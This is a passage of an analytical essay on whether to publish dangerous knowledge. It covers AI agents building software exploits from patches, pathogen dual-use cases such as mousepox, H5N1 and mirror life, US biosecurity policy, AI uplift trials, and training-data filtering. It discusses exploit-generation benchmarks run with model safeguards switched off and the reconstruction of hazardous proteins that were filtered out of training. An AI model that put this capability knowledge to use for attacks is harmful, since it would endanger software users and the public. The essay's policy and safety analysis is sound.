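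Andrews also told Poireault that attackers were already using the libssh2 flaw. They may have learned of it from Exploitarium or from somewhere else. At the time, the maintainers had added a fix to their development code but had not yet released it, so most users had nothing to install.

### When the patch gives the exploit away

Culp argued in 2001 that vendors should release the patch and a warning, and that nobody should release the exploit. That protects users only if attackers can't easily work out the exploit from the patch. Anyone can compare the old program with the new one to see what changed, but turning the difference into an attack used to take considerable expertise and often days or weeks.

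In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents do this. They took 100 real flaws from 53 open-source projects and gave each agent the compiled program from before and after the patch, with no source code and no description of the flaw. An agent could succeed at two levels, either by triggering the flaw with an input that made the old version fail but not the new one, or by building a working exploit and using it to read a secret from a separate test machine. The main tests ran under trusted-access programmes, with the models' safeguards switched off.

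| Model | Flaws triggered, out of 100 | Working exploits | Average cost per flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 6 | $15 |
| Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 | $38 |

Having the patch helped GPT-5.6 exploit the flaws. The researchers also ran it on 20 of them with only the old version. It triggered 11 and exploited two, compared with 18 and five when it had the patched version too. The researchers reviewed all 26 successful runs by hand and found that in 17, the patch had pointed directly to the flaw that the agent exploited. In four others, GPT-5.6 assessed the patched flaw as too weak to be useful and found a better one in the same old program.

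Including failed attempts, each working exploit cost about $140 with GPT-5.6, which would hardly deter a criminal gang. But the test programs lacked some standard protections. When the researchers rebuilt the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited with those protections switched on, it succeeded against only two, though chance and some technical failures account for part of the drop. It seems safe to assume that the protections would not have helped GPT-5.6 exploit the other 80 programs, which it had failed to exploit without them. On that assumption, each exploit would have cost closer to $1,400. That is still cheap for a working exploit against a popular product, and the current cost may well be lower because OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

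These results suggest that once a patch is out, publishing a description or a crash demonstration adds little for an attacker with a good AI agent, but publishing a finished exploit still helps. On 50 of the flaws, giving GPT-5.6 a description changed its number of exploits from 12 to 10, which is probably noise. All three agents could usually produce a crash demonstration themselves. But even the best agent failed to build an exploit for 80 of the 100 flaws, so withholding a finished one still denies attackers something they can't reliably make. Researchers could publish the crash demonstration instead, to let administrators check their patches.

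Attackers may also see the patch before users hear of it. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 entries in the official list of known vulnerabilities for which the fix could be retrieved from GitHub. In 97.1% of cases, developers had made the fix before the vulnerability appeared on the list, and the median gap was 18 days. An attacker with agents reading every change to a project could spend those 18 days building an exploit, while an administrator waiting for the announcement wouldn't know there was anything to install. In that situation, delaying the description mainly withholds information from defenders.

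Costs were lower in other tests. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026) reports an average of $0.97 and eight minutes per vulnerability in Java and JavaScript code. In November 2026 Anyday Security, a company that supplies exploits to defenders, published its own test in *“No Public PoC” Is Dead*. The company gave an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, the patches and official warnings for hundreds of flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and the Linux kernel, and the model produced at least a crash for more than 200 of them. For 80% of the working exploits, there was no public exploit to copy, and the median cost was $25.42.

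The company would clearly benefit if people concluded that defenders need its exploits. It doesn't say exactly how many flaws it tried or how many of the 200 got beyond a crash, and if the median covers only successes, the true cost per exploit is higher. Its result fits Wijayadi and colleagues' finding that crashes were common and exploits much rarer. The more important claim is that anybody can download the model the company used. If so, attackers no longer need access to a commercial model, with its safeguards and records of users' requests.

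### More attacks on old weaknesses

If AI agents can do all this, one would expect more attacks, and on 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) summarizes the NCSC's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers ran AI agents in software frameworks, many of them on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. The frameworks worked faster than human attackers and searched more thoroughly, but they were noisy and therefore easy to detect.

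But according to the agency, the attackers weren't using new weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Its examples include forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces, which are mistakes made by whoever runs the system. Nobody discloses or patches those in the usual sense, so this rise is not good evidence that published exploits, or exploits built from patches, have made things worse. Three weeks earlier, officials had said experts were not yet seeing exploitation rise in step with the number of newly discovered flaws. Both statements can be true, since attackers with agents that can search nonstop may find plenty of forgotten keys before they need a new exploit.

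The frameworks in the NCSC's account were ready-made tools, originally designed for authorized security testing. The agency thought they gave typical attackers no capability that was otherwise out of reach. In this sense attackers already had the knowledge, as the first premise says, but the tools still added to the harm by making attacks easier and faster. So to justify releasing a tool, someone would have to show that attackers can already do what it does just as easily and quickly, not only that they know how.

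Preventing attacks through good practice also depends on organizations following it. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December, after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency wants IT teams to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. In Nappa and colleagues' data, security analysts patched faster than any other group, but still took 18 days to get halfway through patching.

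## Research on dangerous pathogens, where there may be no patch

The NCSC can tell companies to install patches within hours because software vendors write patches. A virologist who publishes a way of making a virus more dangerous usually has nothing comparable to offer. No vendor made the virus, so bad publicity can't push anyone to fix it, and nobody can update people's immune systems the way a vendor updates software. If no fix will ever exist, publication only gives attackers a head start, as the worked example showed. In biology, though, several kinds of defence can usually do part of a patch's job.

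### What could serve as a patch

A vaccine is the closest thing to a patch, because it protects people before they are exposed to the virus. Covid-19 shows roughly how fast one can be developed. Scientists published the new virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine that December, though developers had a head start from years of work on related viruses. Delivery was slower, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

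Flu vaccine makers update their product regularly, but they still need about six months to go from choosing a strain to shipping doses. If a new flu started with ten cases and doubled every week with nothing to slow it, there would be about 84 million cases after 23 weeks, three weeks before the vaccine was ready. Real epidemics slow down as people stay at home or become immune, but the first wave would probably still come before the vaccine.

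Drugs help people who are already ill, but they often take a decade or more to develop and can be much harder to test than a patch. A programmer can test a patch by running the exploit against the repaired program on a spare computer, but researchers can't give volunteers smallpox to see whether a drug cures it, so regulators have to rely on animal tests.

Surveillance teams collect samples from birds, farm animals and patients and look for signs that a dangerous strain is emerging. Laboratories that already do this could start looking for a newly published warning sign within weeks. Finding a strain gives farmers time to cull infected flocks and vaccine makers time to start work, but it doesn't make anyone immune, and surveillance helps only where somebody is taking samples.

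Companies that make DNA to order can also check orders for dangerous sequences. An expert interviewed for 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a collection of eleven views on secrecy in biosecurity, complained that the government gives these companies only some of the sequences it considers dangerous, so they can't check orders against the rest.

All these measures are harder to roll out than a software update, which a company can send to a billion computers overnight and withdraw if it goes wrong. Health workers have to vaccinate people one at a time, and each person has to agree. Some people's immune systems don't respond, protection can fade, and every newborn needs the vaccine. A population can also lose protection it once had. Countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination by around 1980, after the disease was eradicated, so most people alive today have never had the vaccine.

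### Mousepox

Dual-use research produces results that can serve both protection and attack. It became a concern for policymakers in 2001, when Australian scientists looking for a way to control mouse plagues published a paper on a modified mousepox virus. The virus killed all the vaccinated mice, according to *Dual-use decision making*. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which killed more people in the twentieth century than all the wars combined. Critics feared that a similar change could help smallpox overcome its vaccine, then the main defence against it.

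Lewis and colleagues describe the arguments for and against publication. The Australian government leaned towards publication because another group might make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realizing what it could do. Publication would warn careless scientists, who are usually left out of the transparency argument because it is mainly about attackers and vendors. There were also stories of researchers who had quietly destroyed their virus stocks after a surprising result. If those stories are true, their silence left other laboratories at risk of the same accident.

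Other scientists thought that information on how somebody might manipulate smallpox could only endanger the public. A second group at the same institution argued that the result was predictable, so the experiment should never have taken place. If experts could have predicted it, a very capable attacker would have learned little from the paper. But less expert readers would have learned more, and the controversy brought the paper to the attention of many people who would never have read the journal, just as Hobbs's demonstration drew attention to lock-picking.

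The best evidence for publishing the mousepox paper is that it showed vaccination alone might not be enough and prompted work on drugs. But the drug study that Lewis and colleagues cite didn't come out until 2011, and American regulators didn't approve a drug for smallpox until 2018, 17 years after the paper. The anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists later in 2001, which killed five people, may also have prompted some of this work. Governments would have wanted better defences against biological attack after that even if the mousepox paper had never appeared.

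No attacker is known to have used the result in those 17 years, but this is weak evidence that publishing was wise, because an attacker would also have needed smallpox virus, which is extremely hard to get. Lewis and colleagues think the mousepox paper should have had to meet a higher standard than most, because the worst case threatened civilization and the paper supplied a large part of what an attacker would need.

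### The avian flu papers

H5N1 avian flu rarely infects people, but it is often fatal when it does. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), a report for the US Congress, states that the World Health Organization had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths by May 2012. The virus did not pass easily from person to person, and a US government institute paid several groups to find out whether that could change. Two of them, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, independently produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people.

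This was a rediscovery of a sort, since both teams reached the same general conclusion within months of each other, using different methods. But both were specialist laboratories studying the same question with the same funder. Their overlap shows that other leading flu laboratories could probably have reached that conclusion too, though it is much weaker evidence that a terrorist group could have.

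Fouchier presented the work at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", as quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. People therefore knew of the result before the US government's biosecurity advisory board made any recommendation. In December the board asked both teams and their journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the vote was unanimous, and the board's main reason was that the benefits for science and public health didn't justify the security risk.

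The board urged the government to set up a secure way to share the details with people who needed them for public health, but no such system existed. There was also no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research after the authors had submitted them to a journal, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*.

Fouchier objected that public health officials had to know which changes in the virus to look for. That meant telling about 1,000 experts, and he thought no more than ten people could keep a secret. But the two teams, the journals' reviewers and the board must already have included more than ten people, and no full copy seems to have reached the public before the journals printed the papers. Restricted sharing would probably have led to a leak eventually, but it could have kept the details from most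 people for a while.

In February 2012 a small group of public health and flu experts convened by the WHO recommended publishing both papers in full. It was concerned that restricting access to the results could weaken flu surveillance. Under an international agreement, countries that supply virus samples are entitled to share in the benefits of the research, and some might have treated the restrictions as a breach and sent fewer samples.

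The board reversed its position that spring, after seeing revised papers, unpublished data on the disease and a classified security briefing. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and supported publishing a revised version of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. By then the results looked less frightening. Kawaoka's virus had not killed the ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Fouchier's virus spread less well than seasonal flu and caused milder disease. The board didn't rank its reasons, but the paper it supported unanimously was the one with a tested defence, as the transparency argument would require.

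Fouchier had said a few months earlier that only biosecurity experts wanted to hold back and that he hadn't spoken to a single public health specialist who was against publication. But Michael Osterholm, the director of an infectious disease centre, was one of the board members who opposed publishing his paper. He argued that the decision was flawed because the review behind it was flawed. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

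### What surveillance gained

The main security benefit was supposed to be early warning. The mutations that Fouchier's team found had each appeared separately in natural viruses, so laboratories could watch for strains that were accumulating them. Gottron and Shea report that some experts thought existing surveillance wasn't good enough for this, and that looking for a fixed list of mutations might miss others with the same effect. Kawaoka himself thought it more important to look for dangerous traits than for particular mutations.

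Those were predictions made in 2012. Six years later, Lewis and colleagues described the arguments as largely unresolved. They still thought knowing what to look for would help, but gave no example of an outbreak caught this way. Surveillance probably benefited, since laboratories already sequencing flu viruses had better information for interpreting what they found. It is much less clear how much this reduced the danger, because someone still has to sample the right bird and act on the result.

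Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a natural H5N1 pandemic is 1% a year and that publishing the details helps prevent one in fifty of these pandemics. Publication then lowers the risk by 1 in 5,000 a year. If a pandemic started by an attacker or a laboratory accident would be equally deadly, publication saves lives only if it raises the yearly chance of one by less than 1 in 5,000. If publication helps prevent only one natural pandemic in a thousand, that limit falls to 1 in 100,000. Gottron and Shea found no accepted method for estimating these probabilities, so two careful people could easily disagree about whether to publish.

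### Would secrecy have protected the results?

Bruce Schneier and Steven Bellovin, two security experts discussed earlier, doubted that withholding the details would work. In *Lessons from Suppressing Research*, Bellovin concluded that suppression has greater drawbacks than it seems to. He quoted Fouchier's assurance that the work needed a sophisticated team and facilities, and that terrorists had much easier ways to mount a biological attack.

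In *Securing Medical Research*, an essay that accompanied Fouchier's paper in *Science*, Schneier drew on the history of computer security to argue that secrets are fragile and that nobody can recover one once it is out. Other researchers can often fill in missing details once they know that a result is possible. He argued that technical difficulty offers only short-term protection, because today's impossible experiment will be a doctoral thesis in 20 years and a school science project 20 years after that. He also argued that if one country stops a paper, a journal in another will print it.

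Schneier's best point may be that the argument over the papers was largely a distraction. The data would sit on a networked computer whether or not anyone published them, and a skilled and determined attacker can get into almost any network. In Scientific American's *A Crypto Expert's View on Scary Bird Flu Data*, he said it made no difference whether the data came from virology, because they were on the same computers and networks as everything else. A government therefore could not have relied on redaction to keep the details from a hostile intelligence service.

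But some of these arguments conflict. Fouchier considered publication safe because the work was very hard to repeat, while Schneier considered secrecy futile because such difficulty doesn't last. Withholding the details of work that is hard to repeat could keep them from most people for years. If the work is getting easier, more and more people will be able to use the published instructions, which nobody can take back. Publication is safe in the long run only if defences improve faster than attackers' abilities.

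Schneier's own timescale of twenty years supports a reasonable case for delay. That is a very long time in software, but in medicine it is about as long as it took to get from the mousepox paper to an approved smallpox drug. His history of the NSA also describes how American export rules kept Microsoft from building strong encryption into Windows for more than a decade, even though foreign companies filled the gap. That delay was harmful because encryption mainly protects people, but delaying a method for making a virus spread better by the same amount of time might be well worth it.

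Waiting also has the advantage of being reversible. A journal that withholds a detail can print it next year if the risk turns out to be small, as *Science* and *Nature* in effect did, but it can't withdraw a detail once it has been printed. Waiting has risks too, since a natural pandemic could begin in the meantime, but the flu papers show that a delay of some months is feasible. Neither team took its paper to another journal, despite Schneier's warning that somebody else would publish.

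Publishing pathogen research could also do far more harm than publishing software flaws. Publishing software flaws can be a good policy even if it sometimes goes badly, because the failures are mostly limited and the gains accumulate over thousands of cases. One engineered pandemic could outweigh every gain from publishing virology. Schneier acknowledged this difference, writing that a flaw in every copy of Windows is less bad than one in every person. He also asked whether virologists could work with vaccine developers so that a vaccine was ready when the paper came out. This would amount to coordinated disclosure with an embargo of years instead of 90 days, and he admitted that it would not be easy.

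### Botulinum toxin H

Secrecy went wrong in the next case. In 2013 researchers reported an eighth type of botulinum toxin, which causes botulism, and found that the antitoxins for the seven known types didn't neutralize it. They asked to publish without depositing its genetic sequence in a public database, and the journal agreed because nobody had an antitoxin. A journal that strictly applied the transparency argument would have done the same, since under that argument publication should wait for a fix.

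Other laboratories needed access to the toxin to look for a treatment, and Lewis and colleagues point out that withholding the sequence severely limited how many groups could do this work. When other laboratories eventually received the bacteria that made the toxin, they found that it was less novel than the first team had thought and that doctors could already treat it with an existing antitoxin. Their results appeared in a 2016 issue of the journal.

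Paul Keim, acting chairman of the advisory board when it dealt with the flu papers, wrote a commentary on the reassessment. He called it an ethical imperative to let others counter potential harm, and thought it unethical to hold back competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons. A researcher who alone holds a dangerous sequence has less competition, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the researcher is withholding it out of caution or self-interest.

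This is the strongest of the three cases against secrecy, but it doesn't show that the sequence should have been public. The other laboratories corrected the mistake after they received the bacteria directly. A few competent groups with access could probably have done so within months, without anyone publishing the sequence. The original researchers also didn't know they were wrong. If the toxin really had resisted every antitoxin, keeping the sequence out of public databases would have been much easier to defend, although other laboratories would have needed access even more urgently.

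### Who the misusers are

Lewis and colleagues take these cases as evidence that both openness and secrecy can backfire. They also give two odder examples, in which nobody published a method. Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, which suggested to Japan that such weapons were useful, and Japan went on to develop and use them. American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. Secrecy, meanwhile, can mean that well-meaning scientists cause an accident that a colleague could have warned them about.

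Trying to impose secrecy late can combine the disadvantages of secrecy and publication. A public dispute over whether to release a result publicizes it, shows attackers which approach experts fear, and rewards scientists who want attention. The flu papers fit this description well. Lewis and colleagues therefore recommend deciding how to handle dangerous results before the experiment, when there is nothing to leak.

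They also think the decision should depend on who is likely to misuse the information. Publishing an easy discovery does little harm if the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated states, because they probably know it already. But if there are many unsophisticated attackers, even an easy discovery can be worth keeping secret, because many of them would never make it themselves. An attacker who lacks one part of the necessary knowledge gains most from a publication that supplies the hardest part, which can be practical know-how that scientists pick up at the bench and seldom write down, as well as an experimental result.

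The danger of the flu papers was that they might help attackers in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, who had trained virologists but lacked the idea or the details. There were probably few such attackers in 2012, which supports publication, but Lewis and colleagues advise judging a hazard by where the technology is heading as well as where it is now. They also treat uncertainty as a reason for caution, because underestimating a pandemic would do more harm than overestimating one.

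Their general rule is to disclose information in whatever way gives defenders the greatest advantage over attackers. In the flu case, they suggest treating nature as one of the attackers. Publishing more helps people who would misuse the virus, but publishing less makes the natural virus harder to monitor. The rule doesn't settle which danger is greater, but it is a reason to look for a middle course, such as telling surveillance laboratories what to watch for without telling everyone how the team produced its virus. This wouldn't completely separate defensive from harmful uses, since an attacker could also use a list of warning signs to decide what to aim for.

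### A warning without a recipe

In December 2024, 38 scientists publicly warned against creating mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, and natural life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms, and immune systems might fail to recognize it. Scientists outside the group soon took up the question, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. The synthetic biologist John Glass has called creating such organisms "a very, very bad idea" and thinks nearly everyone agrees.

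The warning was public, but it could not have included instructions for making the organisms, because nobody knew how. Ireland (2026) reported in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that they were still strictly hypothetical in July 2026. Defenders didn't need instructions either, because the scientists and funders who might have worked towards mirror life could act on the warning by not doing so. Administrators on Bugtraq, by contrast, needed technical details to protect their networks.

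Software researchers moved from warnings to working code because vendors dismissed the warnings as theoretical. The mirror-life scientists could have been dismissed too, but other biologists could judge much of their argument from what they already knew about immune systems. The toxin H team's central claim was harder to judge, since nobody could test it without the toxin. A warning can probably leave out the dangerous details when experts can check the reasoning using public knowledge.

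The experts interviewed by 80,000 Hours disagree about how much to say. One wants people to talk about biological threats to win support for defences, but without step-by-step descriptions or very specific ideas. Another is irritated when colleagues read a frightening paper and then write another explaining how to misuse it. A third worries that acknowledging a danger can be the most harmful disclosure, and notes that in the early 1940s the possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret. A fourth thinks that exaggerated stories about superviruses built in garages do more to inspire attackers than a realistic account of the cost, the obstacles and the chance of getting caught.

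Al-Qaeda's programme suggests that the third expert's worry is justified. But nobody could quickly misuse the mirror-life warning, since even the best laboratories couldn't yet make such an organism. One of the warning's main advantages was that it reached the people who could prevent the danger long before anyone could exploit it. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that many scientists expect someone to learn how to make one eventually, so this advantage won't last for ever.

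The warning seems to have had some effect. Some scientists have been campaigning for a ban or heavy restrictions, and in July 2026 the US government stopped funding the creation of mirror organisms. Research on a defence has also begun, and Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November that detecting mirror life may now be possible. Ireland writes that prevention is still difficult, partly because mirror-image molecules could lead to better medicines, so scientists need to agree on a boundary between useful chemistry and dangerous biology.

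### American policy since July 2026

The American ban on funding mirror organisms is part of the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced rules from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The policy prohibits federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways and could seriously harm society. Research that might do this needs a favourable review from a new national panel before a federal agency can fund it. Purely computational work is mostly exempt, though the White House will convene a group to monitor it.

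The policy is much milder about publication. Journals "should consider" setting up procedures for reviewing such research, and editors "could consider" examining it more strictly than usual. If a journal asks, the authors must describe the precautions they took. ASPR's official summary, also titled *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), states that the policy isn't meant to impede anyone's ability to publish basic or applied research.

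This caution partly reflects what the government can do. Gottron and Shea noted that the health department had no authority over publishers, and that an earlier attempt to influence a publisher had failed. After the flu dispute, the editors of *Nature* decided not to consider redacting key details or limiting access to them in future. Funding gives the government much more power over scientists than it has over journals.

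The policy applies that power before the experiment starts, roughly as Lewis and colleagues had recommended. When researchers apply, they must consider informational as well as biological risks. A project that goes to the panel also needs a plan for reducing those risks, which may include alerting a journal before submitting a paper. Institutions must also avoid releasing information that compromises national security. This requirement could restrict publication quite severely or hardly at all, depending on how officials interpret it.

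The emphasis on experiments also follows a change in what experts fear. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) observed in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that the debate had largely moved from deliberate misuse to laboratory accidents. Withholding a paper cannot prevent an accident during the original research, though publishing it can contribute to later accidents if other laboratories repeat the work.

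The older rules relied on lists, and Lewis and colleagues pointed out that dangerous work could easily fall outside the list they examined. The new policy replaces the lists with a judgement about risk, which covers more work but is harder to predict. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying the policy could in practice range "from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down the broad categories of research the policy covers would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (ASM 2026).

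Much of the system is also new. Under a presidential order of May 2025, restrictions were due within months, but the deadlines passed without them, as Reason (2025) reported. The July policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance and institutions until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The order's suspension of federally funded work that might be dangerous continues until the guidance and the panel are in place.

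Under the new policy, if federally funded scientists got a surprise like the mousepox result and realized that their work might meet the definition of dangerous research, they would have to stop immediately and notify their institution and funder within 24 hours. The policy has no comparable rule for what to do with the result they already have. The scientists and a journal would probably still decide whether to publish it, as they did in 2001.

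## What AI changes about publishing dangerous knowledge

In 2001 the mousepox paper could inform only people who read virology journals or heard about it from someone who did. A paper published today may also become training data for an AI model. People who would never have found or understood the original can then use the model to get a plain-language explanation of it or to combine it with other papers. Price thought it lucky that for nearly twenty years most thieves didn't notice the explanation of lock-picking in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Authors can count on such luck much less when thieves can question a model trained on the encyclopaedia.

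AI may change both factors in Shevlane and Dafoe's estimate of how much an attacker gains from publication: the chance that the attacker can apply a result and the chance that they wouldn't have discovered it anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an amateur has a 1% chance of being able to apply a paper's result and no chance of discovering it alone. Publication then adds 1 percentage point to the chance that the amateur can use the result. If an AI model that explains the paper raises the chance of applying it to 10%, publication adds 10 points. If the model can also work out the result half the time without the paper, the amateur already has a 5% chance before publication, so publication adds only 5 points. The amateur is more dangerous than without AI, but publication accounts for only half of the danger.

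### 153 novices in a laboratory

Researchers use the word uplift for how much a publication or model increases someone's ability to cause harm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested for uplift with a randomized trial in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

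Participants received training only in laboratory safety and had to work out which methods and materials to use. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so.

The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

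The other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the task of keeping cells alive, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for those models and those users.

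The group without AI shows how far novices get with what is already public. They had search engines, textbooks and online databases, but 71 of 76 failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they mostly lacked the practical skill that Price called "fingers". These results support the view that a published method does little for a beginner, but five beginners did complete the tasks without AI.

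Some features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into one project. Other features probably made AI seem less useful than it can be. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. The trial also included no trained biologists, who can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and the models they tested are now well over a year old.

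### What developers have concluded about newer models

AI companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards when a model might have reached one.

| Threshold | What a model at this level could do | Judgments in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | Meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm | GPT-5.6 models: treated as reached |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons | Mythos 5 and 5.1: treated as reached |
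| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons | Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2: not reached |

Treating the threshold as reached is a precaution, and nobody has measured such an effect. In August 2025 OpenAI applied its High threshold to GPT-5, as it already had to ChatGPT agent, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice in this way. In July 2026 it applied the threshold to all three GPT-5.6 models. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had GPT-5 for the last two weeks, too short a time to show much about GPT-5's effect.

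Anthropic's decisions on the CB-2 threshold have been harder. In June 2026 it called its judgment on Claude Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help attackers who already had plenty of resources. In September it published more detail on the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, which scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts. But biologists who tried to plan attacks with Mythos 5.1 gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields.

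In a defensive exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Three of the five were not specialists in plant disease, and the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the specialists'. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the AI model. But the testers also found errors of scale and figures that turned out to be guesses. People with enough expertise tended to catch these mistakes, while others carried them forward.

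These results are compatible with the trial's. Hong and colleagues measured what beginners could do in the laboratory with models from 2025, while Anthropic mostly measured what trained people could plan on paper with models from 2026. Together, the results suggest that AI has so far helped trained people more than beginners. That moves the danger towards small groups that include some scientists, the attackers to whom published results were already most useful. No trial has yet compared how trained biologists do the laboratory work with and without a current model.

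The CB-2 judgments also come from the company that sells the models. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and to have the risk assessed independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the November model had not crossed the threshold, since no plan in the exercise it describes scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But Mowshowitz wanted to know what score would have crossed it, and doubted that this way of testing would catch a sudden jump in advance.

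### Filling in what the author left out

Schneier objected to redacting the flu papers because other scientists can often supply the missing details. If an AI model can supply them for anyone, leaving them out will protect much less.

There is some evidence that AI models can reconstruct dangerous information left out of their training data. The developers of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, removed sequences relevant to biosafety from its training data. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), testers could still get the model to reconstruct known hazardous proteins from partial information in a large share of attempts.

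But the testers already knew what the protein looked like, so they could tell when the model was right. An attacker trying to reconstruct an unpublished result has nothing to compare the model's answer with and has to test it in a laboratory. Suppose a model offers 20 plausible answers, one of which is right, and each takes a month to test. Finding the right one would take about ten months on average. An expert who could rule out 16 of the wrong ones would need about two and a half months, and a reader of the published paper wouldn't need to search, because the paper reports which answer worked.

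An AI agent can run a software exploit on a spare machine and know within seconds whether it works, but testing in biology takes much longer. Redaction in biology will probably keep some of its value while testing stays slow, and lose it as laboratories become automated or predictions become reliable enough to trust without a test.

### Keeping texts out of the training data

Developers could also try to keep models from learning dangerous information that is already public. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used a keyword list to flag documents that might contain knowledge related to biological threats. In one version, they discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the total. In another, for the last phase of training, a second program reviewed the flagged documents and restored the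 harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The gap in the models' knowledge also withstood attempts to teach them the missing subject with up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, which was more than ten times better than safeguards that developers add after training. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who copies the model also copies the gap in its knowledge, but not a filter that runs on the developer's computers.

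However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. A model that was not trained on a paper can still explain it after finding it online. Filtering is therefore a poor substitute for withholding a dangerous paper, and it works best on information that is already hard to find.

The models were also small, and the researchers stopped training them once the unfiltered one got half the questions right on a test where guessing would get a quarter. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, as ESM3 seems to have done. Even so, *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biology questions models refuse, recommends that developers remove the most hazardous category from training data and open the next most hazardous only to verified scientists.

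### A small class of biological data

Models that work directly on genetic sequences and proteins can't assess a user's intentions or refuse a request, so what they learn in training matters even more. Developers have had to decide for themselves what to leave out of the training data. Iraola Iribarren (2026) reports in *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens* that the team behind Evo 2, an open model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, saying it wanted to prevent the use of Evo for biological weapons.

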